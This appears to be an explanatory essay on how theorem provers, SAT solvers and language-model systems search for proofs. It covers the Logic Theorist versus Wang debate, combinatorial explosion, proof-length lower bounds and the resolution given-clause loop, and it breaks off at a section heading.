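# Brute-force search and guided search: how theorem provers, SAT solvers and language models find proofs

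## What does it mean to search for a proof?

Automated theorem proving is the branch of logic and computer science that studies programs for finding mathematical proofs. Martin Davis wrote one of the earliest such programs in 1954, for the vacuum-tube computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Davis (2001) recalled in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* that its main achievement was proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. Later programs fall into several families. SAT solvers decide whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Saturation provers derive consequences of the axioms and the negated goal until they reach a contradiction. The newest systems rely on language models. In every family, a program must find a proof among an enormous number of candidates, most of them useless, and has time to try only a tiny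 fraction of them.

### A puzzle with four rules

A puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is small enough to search by hand. It concerns strings of the letters M, I and U. There is one axiom, a string that the player may use without proof: MI. Four rules turn a string into another:

1. If the string ends in I, add a U at the end.
2. Double everything after the M.
3. Replace any III with U.
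4. Delete any UU.

Suppose the target is MUI. The current string is the *state*, and one application of a rule is a *move*. MI allows two moves, to MIU and to MII. A second round of moves leads to MIUIU, MIIU and MIIII. A third produces six strings, including MUI, which comes from replacing the first three I's of MIIII with a U. After each move, the player applies the *goal test* by comparing the new string with the target. The solution (MI, MII, MIIII, MUI) takes three moves, so its *depth* is 3.

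The six states explored on the way had 11 legal moves in total, an average of about 1.8 each. This average is the *branching factor*, written b. The *search space* is the set of all candidates that a method could in principle try, here every sequence of legal moves that starts from MI. It is infinite because rule 2 always applies.

The order of search matters even in this toy system. A player who always doubles first will write MII, MIIII, MIIIIIIII and so on forever, without ever reaching MUI, while one who finishes each round before starting the next will eventually reach every derivable string. Both players are *sound*, meaning that they never accept a false statement as proved (here, they never call a string derivable when it isn't). Only the round-by-round player is *complete*, meaning that, given unlimited time, the player will find a proof whenever one exists.

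A complete search finds a proof if one exists, but it may never stop if none does. If the target is MU, for example, the round-by-round search runs forever without an answer. A short argument shows that MU cannot be derived. The axiom contains one I. Rule 2 doubles the number of I's, rule 3 removes three, and the other rules leave the number unchanged, so it can never become a multiple of three. MU has zero I's, and zero is a multiple of three. This argument rules out infinitely many candidates without testing any of them. *Exhaustive search* accounts for every possibility, either by testing a candidate or by proving that it cannot succeed. A method that always stops with a correct yes or no is a *decision procedure*.

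### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a rule to earlier statements. The four strings from MI to MUI form such a proof. A *verifier* is a program that checks a finished candidate proof. Here it has to check three rule applications, while the person who found the proof had to look at 11 moves.

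The gap is small here only because the proof is short. The work of checking a proof grows with its length, whereas the work of finding one grows with the number of candidates, which multiplies by roughly b with every extra step. Dean and Naibo (2024) make the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, where they say that discovering a proof typically requires unbounded search and verifying one does not. Checking is usually easy, but a program can produce a proof so long that even reading it is a burden.

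Mathematicians rarely write formal proofs by hand. Even a rigorous textbook proof leaves out much of the logical detail that a machine needs. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, helps to fill it in. The user usually issues a command, called a tactic, and the software applies it to the current proof state, checks that the step is correct and returns a list of the remaining subgoals (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, *Thinking Machines*, 2026). In terms of the puzzle, this list is the state and a tactic is a move.

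A language model can take over the user's part. It is a trained network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Asperti and colleagues treat this too as a series of states and actions, where the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far and the action is the next token. This process doesn't guarantee that the text is logically correct. One common remedy is to sample dozens or thousands of complete attempts and keep those that a proof checker accepts. If the checker is sound, the combination is sound even if the model is unreliable.

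### Coverage, order and knowledge

The terms "brute" and "sophisticated" don't separate search methods very well, though people often use them to do so. Dean and Naibo, for instance, count a classical theorem prover, a SAT solver and a system built on a language model all as brute force, because each refines a procedure that generates and tests candidates. In its narrowest sense, "brute force" covers only *plain enumeration*, which lists candidates in a fixed order and tests each one. Splitting the contrast into three questions is more useful.

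- **Coverage.** Does the method account for every possibility? If it does, its failure to find a proof is informative. If it doesn't, failure may only mean bad luck.
- **Order.** What decides which candidate comes next? It may be a fixed list, a *heuristic* (a rule written by people that decides what to try first, without a guarantee of success) or the output of a trained model.
- **Knowledge.** Does whatever lies behind that order come from nowhere, from people or from training?

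| Method | Does it account for every possibility? | What decides the order? | Where does the knowledge come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain enumeration | Yes in a finite space; in an infinite one it reaches each candidate eventually but never finishes | A fixed list, often shortest first | Nowhere, beyond the rules of the problem |
| SAT solver | Yes, in the standard complete designs: it finds a solution or proves that none exists | Heuristics that react to dead ends met during the run | People, plus facts that the solver derives as it goes |
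| Saturation prover | In principle, if every derived statement eventually gets its turn; in practice time often runs out first | Heuristics that rank the derived statements | Mostly people |
| Learned step choice | Only if the surrounding search keeps the moves that the model ranks low | A trained model's scores for moves and positions | Training, on human proofs or on the system's own attempts |
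| Language model writing whole proofs | No: it samples a limited number of attempts | Chance, weighted by the model's probabilities | Training, largely on text that people wrote |

The answers vary independently. A SAT solver is as exhaustive as plain enumeration but tests almost no possibilities individually. The knowledge that makes this possible comes largely from practice, and Sidorov, Van der Linden and colleagues call the tuning and improvement of solvers "largely heuristic and empirical". Saturation provers show that a guarantee of coverage is of little use without a good search order. Many of them build on resolution, a single rule of inference that J. A. Robinson published in 1965. The rule is complete for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", but Davis notes that resolution alone could easily produce many thousands of clauses (statements of the form "this or that or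 that") without reaching a proof. The practical problem then became choosing the order in which to apply the rule.

Exhaustive generation is still used, and it suits the search for shortest proofs because every shorter candidate has to be ruled out. In *Application for a Computing Time Project on the RWTH Compute Cluster*, Discher (2026) asks for another year of supercomputer time for an exhaustive generator that looks for the shortest proofs in very small systems of logic.

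### The Logic Theorist and Wang's reply

Researchers were arguing over clever and exhaustive methods soon after the field began. In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist, a program to find proofs in the propositional calculus, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". They took their problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. *Principia* starts this logic from five axioms. Its main rule, detachment, lets one infer B from A and "if A then B". RAND's summary of the 1956 report *The Logic Theory Machine* contrasts the program's heuristic methods, which resemble those of human problem solvers, with "the systematic algorithms ordinarily employed in computation".

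The Logic Theorist works mainly backwards. Given a theorem to prove, it searches the axioms and the theorems it already has for one from which the goal would follow in a single step. If that fails, it may still find a formula that would be enough to prove the goal if it were itself proved. This formula becomes a subproblem. The program tries a quick substitution on it and, if that doesn't work, puts it at the end of a list for later. Theorem 2.01, "(P implies not-P) implies not-P", is an easy case. Axiom 1.2 is "(A or A) implies A", and substituting not-P for A gives "(not-P or not-P) implies not-P". *Principia* defines "P implies Q" as "not-P or Q", so "not-P or not-P" can be rewritten as "P implies not-P", which gives the theorem.

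In the summer of 1956 the Logic Theorist existed only on paper, and its designers had family members and students act out its parts. According to Shrager's *Executable Archaeology* (2026), its famous result, proofs of 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, comes from runs in 1957 on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer. Shrager also got a 1963 version of the code running again. Under a fixed limit on effort, it proved 16 of 23 theorems in a few seconds on a laptop, a run that would probably have taken hours on the JOHNNIAC. It proved that P implies not-not-P but failed to prove the converse, which can be checked with a two-row truth table.

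Newell, Shaw and Simon considered an exhaustive search that they called the British Museum algorithm. It works through all possible proofs until one ends in the right theorem. They estimated that proving a single theorem, 2.45, this way would take thousands of years of computing time.

Hao Wang, a logician, answered with three programs that he wrote for an IBM 704 in the summer of 1958 and described in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). The first handles the propositional calculus, and it does so without detachment. That omission is what makes it work. To apply detachment backwards one has to guess A, and A could be any formula at all, so the number of possible moves has no limit. Wang built instead on rules that go back to the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen. They act on *sequents*, pairs of lists with an arrow between them. A sequent holds if some formula on the left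 is false or some formula on the right is true. Each backward step removes one logical connective, so the process must end. Theorem 2.45, "if neither P nor Q, then not P", takes three steps (¬ stands for "not" and ∨ for "or"):

- Start: ¬(P ∨ Q) ⇒ ¬P
- Move the first negated formula across: ⇒ ¬P, P ∨ Q
- Do the same with ¬P: P ⇒ P ∨ Q
- Split the "or": P ⇒ P, Q

P now appears on both sides, so the sequent holds whatever P and Q are. If a branch had ended with no letter on both sides, it would have given a counterexample. The program always takes the leftmost connective, and the form of the sequent determines which rule to apply. Some rules create two branches, and the program has to finish both, but it never has to estimate which move is promising.

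Wang's program proved theorem 2.45 in about 3 seconds, compared with 12 minutes for the Logic Theorist. It also proved theorem 2.31 in about 6 seconds, where the Logic Theorist had failed after 23 minutes. It proved all 52 theorems in less than 5 minutes and went through some 220 from the first five chapters in about 37 minutes, of which less than 3 were spent on calculation and the rest on reading cards and printing. The programs ran on different machines, so the method can't account for the whole speed-up, but faster hardware alone would not explain why Wang's program proved all 52 theorems when the Logic Theorist had missed 14.

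Wang expected people to call the comparison unfair but made it anyway, remarking that the other side had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". One point of the criticism seems to me hard to reject.

The British Museum algorithm is very weak, so outperforming it is little evidence against exhaustive methods in general. Wang's procedure is complete and uses no heuristics, but it is very different from plain enumeration. Its rules were chosen using knowledge from decades of work by logicians, and they remove the need to choose between moves.

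The episode is much weaker evidence on whether heuristics are worth having. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a theory of how people solve problems, not a fast generator of propositional proofs. Davis faults both sides, because Wang did not quite understand this aim and the three designers invited his attack by implying that the British Museum algorithm was the only alternative to heuristics. The two programs' outputs also differed. Davis (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, points out that Wang's program received only the statements of the theorems and did not attempt proofs in the style of Whitehead and Russell.

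That difference is a weaker defence of the Logic Theorist than it looks, because Emil Post had in effect shown in 1921 how to convert a truth table into a proof in *Principia*'s own system. Forward generation with detachment has also become practical for theorems of roughly this kind. *CD Tools* (2022) describes a run that started from three axioms of the logician Jan Łukasiewicz and found 68 theses from his book in about two and a half minutes. The run was helped by limits on formula size taken from the 68 theses themselves, and it kept only 3,000 results in its cache at a time.

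Wang's method also had limits, which *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* acknowledges. A proof can double in length with each additional connective. One theorem with 13 occurrences of "if and only if" needed a proof of about 16,000 lines, although it contains only three letters, so its truth table has only eight rows. The program also proved every theorem from scratch, whereas the Logic Theorist could build on earlier results.

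First-order logic is a larger obstacle because it has no general decision procedure. Wang's third program proved about 85% of the more than 150 *Principia* theorems in this area in about an hour, but all of those theorems fall within a simple part of the logic that does have a decision procedure. Outside that part, Wang's method has to try one set of substitutions after another, possibly forever. Wang observed that people often spot the right substitutions without going through all the earlier ones. A program would need strategies to do the same, and the difficulty was finding ones that were general enough.

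## Why does combinatorial explosion defeat plain enumeration?

Every extra step in a search multiplies the number of candidates, which hinders both the British Museum algorithm and Wang's unguided substitutions. If each position offers b moves, there are b sequences of one move, b × b sequences of two moves, and b^d sequences of d moves. Researchers call this growth the *combinatorial explosion*. In the MIU puzzle, b was about 1.8 and the solution had a depth of 3. The formula gives 1.8^3, or about six, and the third round did produce six strings.

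With b = 30 and d = 20, there are 30^20 sequences, or about 3.5 × 10^29. A computer that tests a billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to test them all. Nearly all of the search time is spent on the deepest level, because there are 29 times as many sequences of length 20 as shorter sequences combined.

Faster hardware helps little, because each extra step multiplies the work by 30. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two steps deeper (log 1000 / log 30). In a year, the slower computer could test every sequence of up to 11 steps and the faster one every sequence of up to 13. Reducing b or d helps far more. Ruling out half of the moves at each position (b = 15) makes the number of 20-step sequences a million times smaller. Halving the depth leaves 30^10 sequences, which the slower computer could test in a week.

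The count b^d assumes that every sequence of moves leads to a new position, which is often false. In the puzzle, for example, one of the moves from MIIII leads back to MIU. A program can skip these repeats, but only if it stores the positions it has already reached. For other rules, b^d is too low. With backward detachment, for instance, b is infinite.

### What guidance buys

Suppose a guide proposes one move at each position, and the move is right with probability p, meaning that the program can still finish the proof in the remaining number of steps. An attempt at a d-step proof succeeds only if all d moves are right, which has probability p^d. If the attempts are independent, one success takes 1/p^d attempts on average. This is the earlier formula with 1/p in place of b. A guide that picks at random among 30 moves, only one of which is right, has p = 1/30 and needs 30^20 attempts on average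 for a 20-step proof.

| Chance of a right step (p) | Average attempts, 20-step proof | Average attempts, 100-step proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1/30 (blind choice) | 3.5 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^147 |
| 0.5 | about 1 million | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 0.9 | about 8 | about 38,000 |
| 0.99 | about 1.2 | about 2.7 |

A guide that is wrong half the time therefore makes a hopeless search routine, at least for proofs of 20 steps. It would be worth using even if it made each step a thousand times slower, because searching two levels deeper without a guide increases the work by at least that much. The number of attempts still grows exponentially, though, and the second column of attempts shows how quickly a mediocre guide becomes useless on longer proofs.

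These figures assume that p is the same at every step. Suppose a proof has 19 easy steps, where the guide is right 95% of the time, and one unusual step, where it is right once in a thousand tries. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but it needs about 2,650 attempts instead of eight. If it never proposes the unusual step, it will never find the proof. The figures also assume independence, which can fail because a guide with a systematic blind spot will repeat the same mistake. For theorems with many different proofs, the figures can overestimate the attempts needed, because more than one move is right and p is higher than it looks.

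In this model, the program also gets no feedback until it finishes an attempt. If it could recognise a wrong move immediately, it would need on average only 1/p tries per step, or d/p in total. At p = 0.5 and d = 20, that is 40 tries instead of about a million. A proof assistant gives some of this feedback by rejecting illegal steps, but it accepts legal steps that lead nowhere. The practical value of a guided search therefore depends largely on how early it can abandon a bad line.

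### Limits from logic and complexity theory

So far d has been a known number, but in ordinary mathematics nobody knows in advance how long a proof will be, and no general method can supply a limit. Dean and Naibo set out two classical results about any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. The standard example is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Provability from such axioms is *semi-decidable*, meaning that some program answers "yes" to every provable statement and runs forever on every other one. It is also *undecidable*, meaning that no program can correctly answer "yes" or "no" for every statement.

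It follows that no computable formula gives the maximum length of a shortest proof for theorems of a given length. With such a formula, a program could decide provability by testing every candidate proof up to that maximum and answering "no" if none worked. Some short theorems must therefore have only extraordinarily long proofs. Limiting the search to proofs of at most, say, a million symbols makes the problem decidable, because the list of candidates is finite, but it doesn't remove the combinatorial explosion.

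Propositional logic is decidable, since a truth table with n variables has 2^n rows and a program can check them all. The difficulty is finding a faster method. SAT, the problem that SAT solvers decide, is *NP-complete*. This means that a program can check a proposed assignment in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length), and that every other problem whose solutions are this easy to check can be translated efficiently into SAT. A polynomial-time method for SAT would therefore solve all of them in polynomial time. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem. Most researchers believe that none does, but nobody has proved it.

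Proving a propositional theorem means showing that *no* assignment makes its negation true, so no single assignment can serve as evidence. It is an open question whether some proof format could always provide short evidence instead. Hirsch (2026), in *Boolean Satisfiability*, explains that this is equivalent to asking whether NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. Even if short proofs always exist, finding them could still be hard.

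Every decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic is extremely slow on some sentences, and the proof of this relies on no unproved assumption. Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication. It can express, for example, that every number has the form y + y or y + y + 1. Mojżesz Presburger published a decision procedure for it in 1930. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every decision procedure and every sufficiently large n, some sentence of length n takes the procedure more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps. If c were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the bound would be about 4 billion steps at n = 50 and more than 10^308 at n = 100.

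The theorem also covers nondeterministic procedures, which can guess perfectly at every choice. According to the abstract of *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (1998 reprint), the same bound applies to the shortest proofs in any complete set of axioms that are easy to recognise. Within that bound, the choice of axioms still greatly affects proof length. Daoud and Pakhomov (2026) compared axioms that allow induction on arbitrary formulas with natural alternatives that avoid formulas of unbounded complexity. Full induction makes some proofs shorter by at least a double exponential. They also showed that every true sentence has a proof of at most triple exponential size.

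### Lighthill, McCarthy and Rabin

By the early 1970s these ideas had become an argument against AI. Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge hydrodynamicist, to assess the field as an outsider. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill (1973) singled out failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The arithmetic above supports him on this point, since a thousandfold increase in speed extends the search by only two steps.

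Lighthill also argued that heuristic methods worked because they stored large amounts of human knowledge about the problem. He considered this a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI, because the programs depended on thinking that people had already done. His report led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought that Lighthill had presented a familiar problem as a discovery. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he replied that researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some of them had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. In chess, he wrote, the first programmers assumed that the most important knowledge lay in the formula that scores a final position,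 but experiments showed that deciding which lines of play to examine mattered more.

McCarthy's reply is convincing about the explosion but less convincing about where a program's knowledge comes from. If all guidance has to come from people who have already solved similar problems, a program may save them work without getting far beyond them. Where else the knowledge could come from was an open question, although Lighthill treated this limit as a settled fact about heuristics. Programs that learn from their own attempts are one possible answer.

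Michael Rabin's objection was more mathematical. His *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* (1974), a paper for a congress in Stockholm, started from the Presburger bound. In the passage that Dean and Naibo quote, Rabin suggested that the bad behaviour of theorem provers might be inherent. He wrote that even the shortest proof or decision for rather short sentences would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impractically long.

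The theorem guarantees only that, for any given procedure, there is at least one terrible sentence of each large length. It doesn't show how common such sentences are or whether anyone would want to prove them. Rabin did present his conclusion as a possibility, but his case against AI depends mostly on the step from "some" to "almost all", which needs separate evidence.

### When every proof is long

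Better guidance reduces the number of attempts, but it can't shorten the shortest proof. Even with p = 1, when a program succeeds on its first attempt, it still has to write down all d steps, and sometimes d is itself exponential.

The classic example is the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each needs its own. A resolution prover proves this by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. Each pair of a pigeon and a hole has a variable meaning "this pigeon is in this hole". One clause for each pigeon requires it to be in hole 1 or hole 2 and so on, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons prevents both from being in that hole. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, this makes 110 variables and 561 clauses. The resolution rule takes two clauses, "A or x" and "B or not-x", and derives "A or B". The proof is complete when the prover derives an empty clause.

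Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that no polynomial bounds the length of resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Nordström and de Rezende (2023) give a precise form of the result in *Lecture 20*, which states that there is a δ > 0 such that, for all large n, every resolution proof of the principle has at least 2^(δn) steps. This bound holds whatever order a program searches in.

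To rule out all short proofs at once, Nordström and de Rezende use a courtroom game that Pavel Pudlák devised. A defendant claims to have put n + 1 pigeons into n holes. A prosecutor asks questions such as "Is pigeon 3 in hole 5?", writes down the answers and may erase old ones. The prosecutor wins once the notes contain a contradiction, either two pigeons in one hole or one pigeon excluded from every hole. The prosecutor has a poor memory and follows an instruction book with a page for every set of notes that could come up.

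Reading a resolution proof backwards turns it into such a book. The prosecutor starts at the final contradiction, asks about the variable that the last step eliminated, and moves to whichever earlier clause the answer makes false. Each clause of the proof accounts for at most two pages, so a short proof would give a thin book.

The defendant can defeat any thin book. Before the trial, the defendant secretly matches n/4 random pigeons with random holes, and answers questions about those pigeons to fit the matching. For any other pigeon, the defendant answers "no" until the notes exclude half of the holes for that pigeon, then commits to a free hole. To win, the prosecutor must at some point have detailed notes on at least n/4 pigeons. But any one page with that much detail is compatible with only an exponentially small fraction of the possible secret matchings, so a book that wins against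 all of them needs exponentially many pages, and the proof must be exponentially long too.

A person can see that the principle is true by counting, or by an induction that removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. Stephen Cook turned the induction into a short formal proof in the 1970s. Suppose pigeon D is in hole 1, pigeon B is in hole 3, and the proof removes D and hole 3. B then moves into hole 1, which D has left. In general, a pigeon p is in hole h of the smaller arrangement if it was there already, or if p was in the removed hole and the removed pigeon was in h. Cook's proof introduces a new variable for each such statement and derives the clauses of the smaller problem from those of the larger one. It repeats this until two pigeons have to share one hole.

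Resolution that can also define new variables in this way is called *extended resolution*. Cook's proof needs on the order of n^4 clauses. In *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022) reduced this to about 2.5n^3 by also defining variables that state more compactly that a hole has at most one occupant. They constructed their proof by hand, though a few specialised programs had already found proofs that grow at the same rate. On these formulas, standard SAT solvers essentially look only for ordinary resolution proofs, so they need exponential time.

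The counting argument is also short, without new definitions, in a system called *cutting planes*, whose statements are inequalities instead of clauses. If each variable is 1 for true and 0 for false, adding up the conditions on the pigeons gives a total of at least n + 1, and adding up the conditions on the holes gives a total of at most n. Hirsch shows that this derivation has polynomial length. Other formulas, however, need exponentially long proofs in cutting planes. One family describes a graph that contains m points all joined to one another, but whose points can be coloured with m − 1 colours so that no two joined points match.

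### The cost of doing without lemmas

Lemmas shorten proofs for a similar reason. For example, a rule might allow a move of one square along a row of numbered squares. Using the rule twice proves a lemma that allows a move of two squares, using that lemma twice proves one that allows a move of four, and each further lemma doubles the distance. Ten lemmas, with 20 applications in all, are enough to move 1,024 squares, which would otherwise take 1,024 applications of the original rule. Twenty lemmas need only 40 applications to replace more than a million.

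In Gentzen's sequent systems, the *cut* rule allows a proof to use a lemma. Gentzen proved that a procedure called *cut elimination* converts any proof with cuts into one without them. Carbone (1999) describes the resulting proof as simpler in structure but much larger, because it consists of many copies of the same subproofs, which may themselves consist of copies of others.

In first-order logic the growth can be far worse than in the example of the squares. Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, constructed a series of statements whose proofs with cut grow only linearly, but no fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^n)), bounds the length of their cut-free proofs. One of these statements has a proof of 253 sequents with cut, but a resolution proof needs at least 10^19200 clauses. No search strategy could help a resolution prover with that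 statement, because even the shortest resolution proof is far too large to fit in the observable universe.

Some provers leave out cut because of its effect on the branching factor, b. A prover that works backwards with cut has to guess a lemma, the same difficulty that Wang avoided by leaving out detachment. Extended resolution has a similar problem, since there is no limit to the variables one could define. Cut and extension both reduce d, sometimes astronomically, but they make b infinite. Wang accepted a larger d to keep b finite, which worked well on the short theorems of *Principia* but would have been disastrous on Orevkov's.

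Guidance could matter most in finding useful lemmas. In the example with b = 30 and d = 20, a lemma exactly halfway through the proof would replace one search of 30^20 sequences with two of 30^10, and the billion-per-second computer would finish both in two weeks. But almost every formula that a program could try as a lemma is useless, and plain enumeration cannot distinguish the useful ones.

### Are the problems people pose easier than the worst case?

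Worst-case theorems apply to families of problems, and a hard family can contain easy members. SAT is NP-complete, but a fast method exists for formulas whose clauses each have at most two literals (variables or their negations). Testing whether a number of the form 2^m − 1 is prime is easier than testing an arbitrary number of the same size. Dean and Naibo raise the possibility that the open questions mathematicians choose to study are also unusual, either easier or harder than typical statements. They regard this as a serious issue for their own claim that finding proofs is inherently difficult.

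Experience with SAT suggests that many practical problems are much easier than the worst case, and that the size of the search space is a poor measure of difficulty. Nordström (2015), in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, reports that solvers handle real-world formulas with millions of variables, often in close to linear time, but that even the best solvers fail on specially constructed formulas with a few hundred variables.

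Some triples of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, satisfy a² + b² = c². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solving to show that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no such triple is all one colour, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. There are 2^7825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, roughly 10^2355, yet the computation took two days on a supercomputer. *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (2016) attributes this to the pattern of the triples, which must have helped the solver, since formulas of this kind are in general as hard as any in SAT.

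Such successes are a biased sample, because people hear about the problems that solvers settle and seldom about the runs that someone stopped after a month. Industrial formulas also come from circuits and programs that engineers designed to be manageable, whereas an open question in number theory may not be manageable.

Any guide needs some regularity to exploit. Suppose that exactly one of N candidates is correct and that nothing the program has seen so far makes one untested candidate more likely than another. Then every order of testing takes (N + 1)/2 tests on average. A guide can do better only if the correct candidates share a pattern that it can detect in the statement, the current position or the proofs of earlier theorems.

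Guided search can also fail on very regular formulas. In the pigeonhole formulas, for example, swapping any two pigeons leaves the formula unchanged. A person easily uses this symmetry in a proof, but resolution has no short way to express it, so a guide limited to resolution steps can't use it even if it detects the pattern.

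## How do automated theorem provers search?

Most provers for first-order logic build on resolution, even though resolution has no short proof of the pigeonhole principle. A saturation prover works from the negated goal towards a contradiction, so it has the same target for every theorem.

### A refutation in five steps

S(x, y) means that x is the same size as y. One axiom is that everything is the same size as itself. Another, close to Euclid's first common notion, is that if x is the same size as both y and z, then y is the same size as z. The goal is to prove that if a is the same size as b, and b is the same size as c, then a is the same size as c.

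The prover starts by negating the goal. If the goal is false, there are three things, which the prover names a, b and c, such that S(a, b) and S(b, c) are true but S(a, c) is false. It then turns everything into clauses, in which "if P and Q, then R" becomes "not-P or not-Q or R":

1. S(x, x)
2. ¬S(x, y) or ¬S(x, z) or S(y, z)
3. S(a, b)
4. S(b, c)
5. ¬S(a, c)

The variables x, y and z can stand for anything. Given an axiom that every x has some larger y, the prover uses a name for that y that depends on x, such as f(x).

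Resolution cancels a statement in one clause against its negation in another, but if the clauses contain variables, the two statements may need a substitution before they match. *Unification* finds the most general substitution that works, or determines that none exists. For example, S(y, z) and S(a, c) match if y = a and z = c, but S(x, x) and S(a, c) never match, because x can't be both a and c. Wang's method had to try one set of substitutions after another, whereas unification computes the substitution from the two statements. It leaves every other variable open, so a single step can cover infinitely many cases.

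| New clause | Parents | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 6. ¬S(x, a) or ¬S(x, c) | 2 and 5 | y = a, z = c |
| 7. ¬S(b, a) | 6 and 4 | x = b |
| 8. ¬S(x, y) or S(y, x) | 2 and 1 | z = x |
| 9. S(b, a) | 8 and 3 | x = a, y = b |
| 10. Empty clause (contradiction) | 7 and 9 | none |

Clause 8 means that if x is the same size as y, then y is the same size as x. The prover derived this lemma itself, in the same way as any other clause.

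### Equations

A prover could treat equality like S, with axioms for its properties and a further axiom for each function. But these axioms combine with almost every clause that contains an equation, so the search produces too many new clauses. Most provers use a special rule instead. *Paramodulation* uses unification to make terms match, then replaces equals with equals inside another clause. *Superposition* is a more restrictive version that ranks terms, roughly from simple to complex, and never replaces a term with a higher-ranked one.

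Two of the axioms for groups are (x·y)·z = x·(y·z) and u⁻¹·u = 1. The left side of the second matches the part x·y of the first, which gives the term (u⁻¹·u)·z. Applying the second axiom to this term gives 1·z, and applying the first gives u⁻¹·(u·z), so these two results must be equal. A third axiom, 1·z = z, simplifies the new equation to u⁻¹·(u·z) = z. Without the ranking of terms, a prover could also use the third axiom backwards and turn z into 1·z, then 1·(1·z), and so on forever.

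### The given-clause loop

Most saturation provers use a loop that William McCune's prover Otter made popular. The *active* clauses are those the prover has already combined with one another, and the *passive* clauses are those it has not yet processed.

```
passive = clauses from the axioms and the negated goal
active  = nothing
while passive is not empty:
    given = pick one clause from passive
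    simplify given, using the active clauses
    if given is the empty clause: report a proof and stop
    if given is redundant: throw it away and pick again
    use given to simplify or delete active clauses
    move given to active
    combine given with every active clause, itself included
    add the non-trivial results to passive
report that the goal does not follow
```

The main choice in the loop is which clause to pick as the given clause. Suppose the loop always picks the clause with the fewest symbols. In the example about size, it first picks clauses 1, 3, 4 and 5, which have three symbols each and can't be combined with one another. It then picks clause 2, which produces eight nontrivial new clauses, only two of which are needed for the refutation above.

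Small clauses are promising because they are closer to the empty clause, usually produce smaller results, and often make many larger clauses superfluous. But a proof may need a clause of 40 symbols, which could wait behind billions of smaller ones, so provers also pick the oldest waiting clause from time to time. CASC's *Entrants' System Descriptions* (2026), a collection of developers' notes on their entries in that year's world championship for theorem provers, gives typical settings in its entry for mrs, a prover that makes every fifth or sixth pick by age and the rest by weight. E, one of the leading provers, can also favour clauses that share symbols with the goal. People wrote these rules, which use no knowledge of the theorem's subject.

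### Possibilities that the prover never tries

Better picks change only the order of the search, but other techniques make it smaller. Some do this by preventing the prover from generating certain clauses. In one of these, the prover marks one negative statement in a clause and can resolve the clause only on that statement until it is gone. If the prover marks ¬S(x, y) in clause 2, the fifth pick produces two new clauses instead of eight. The refutation in the table is then not allowed, because its first step used a different part of clause 2, but there is another five-step refutation: clauses 2 and 3 give "¬S(a, z) or S(b, z)", clause 1 turns this into S(b, a), resolving that with clause 2 gives "¬S(b, z) or S(a, z)", clause 4 turns this into S(a, c), and clause 5 contradicts it.

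Provers also delete clauses they have already generated. A clause *subsumes* another if a substitution turns it into part of the other. For example, S(x, x) subsumes "S(b, b) or S(a, c)", so the prover can delete the longer clause. Rewriting replaces a term with a simpler equal one, so the prover keeps one version of a fact instead of dozens. The prover also discards clauses that are always true, such as "P or not-P".

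A prover can delete this much and remain complete, though that isn't obvious. Leo Bachmair and Harald Ganzinger gave the standard argument in the early 1990s. If every waiting clause is eventually processed and the loop still never derives the empty clause, then one can describe a situation in which all the clauses are true, so the goal didn't follow from the axioms.

The construction of the model goes through all variable-free instances of the clauses from smallest to largest. Whenever an instance would otherwise be false, its largest statement is made true. If any instances were still false at the end, the prover's inference rules could combine the smallest of them with the instance that caused the conflict. The result would be an even smaller false instance, which is impossible. A redundant clause follows from smaller clauses, so it can never be the smallest false one, and deleting it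 does no harm.

This guarantee often doesn't hold in practice, because many provers discard every clause above a certain size to save memory, or ignore some of the axioms to save time. Prover9, Otter's successor, isn't guaranteed to be complete, so it can run out of clauses even when the goal is provable.

### Why provers run many strategies

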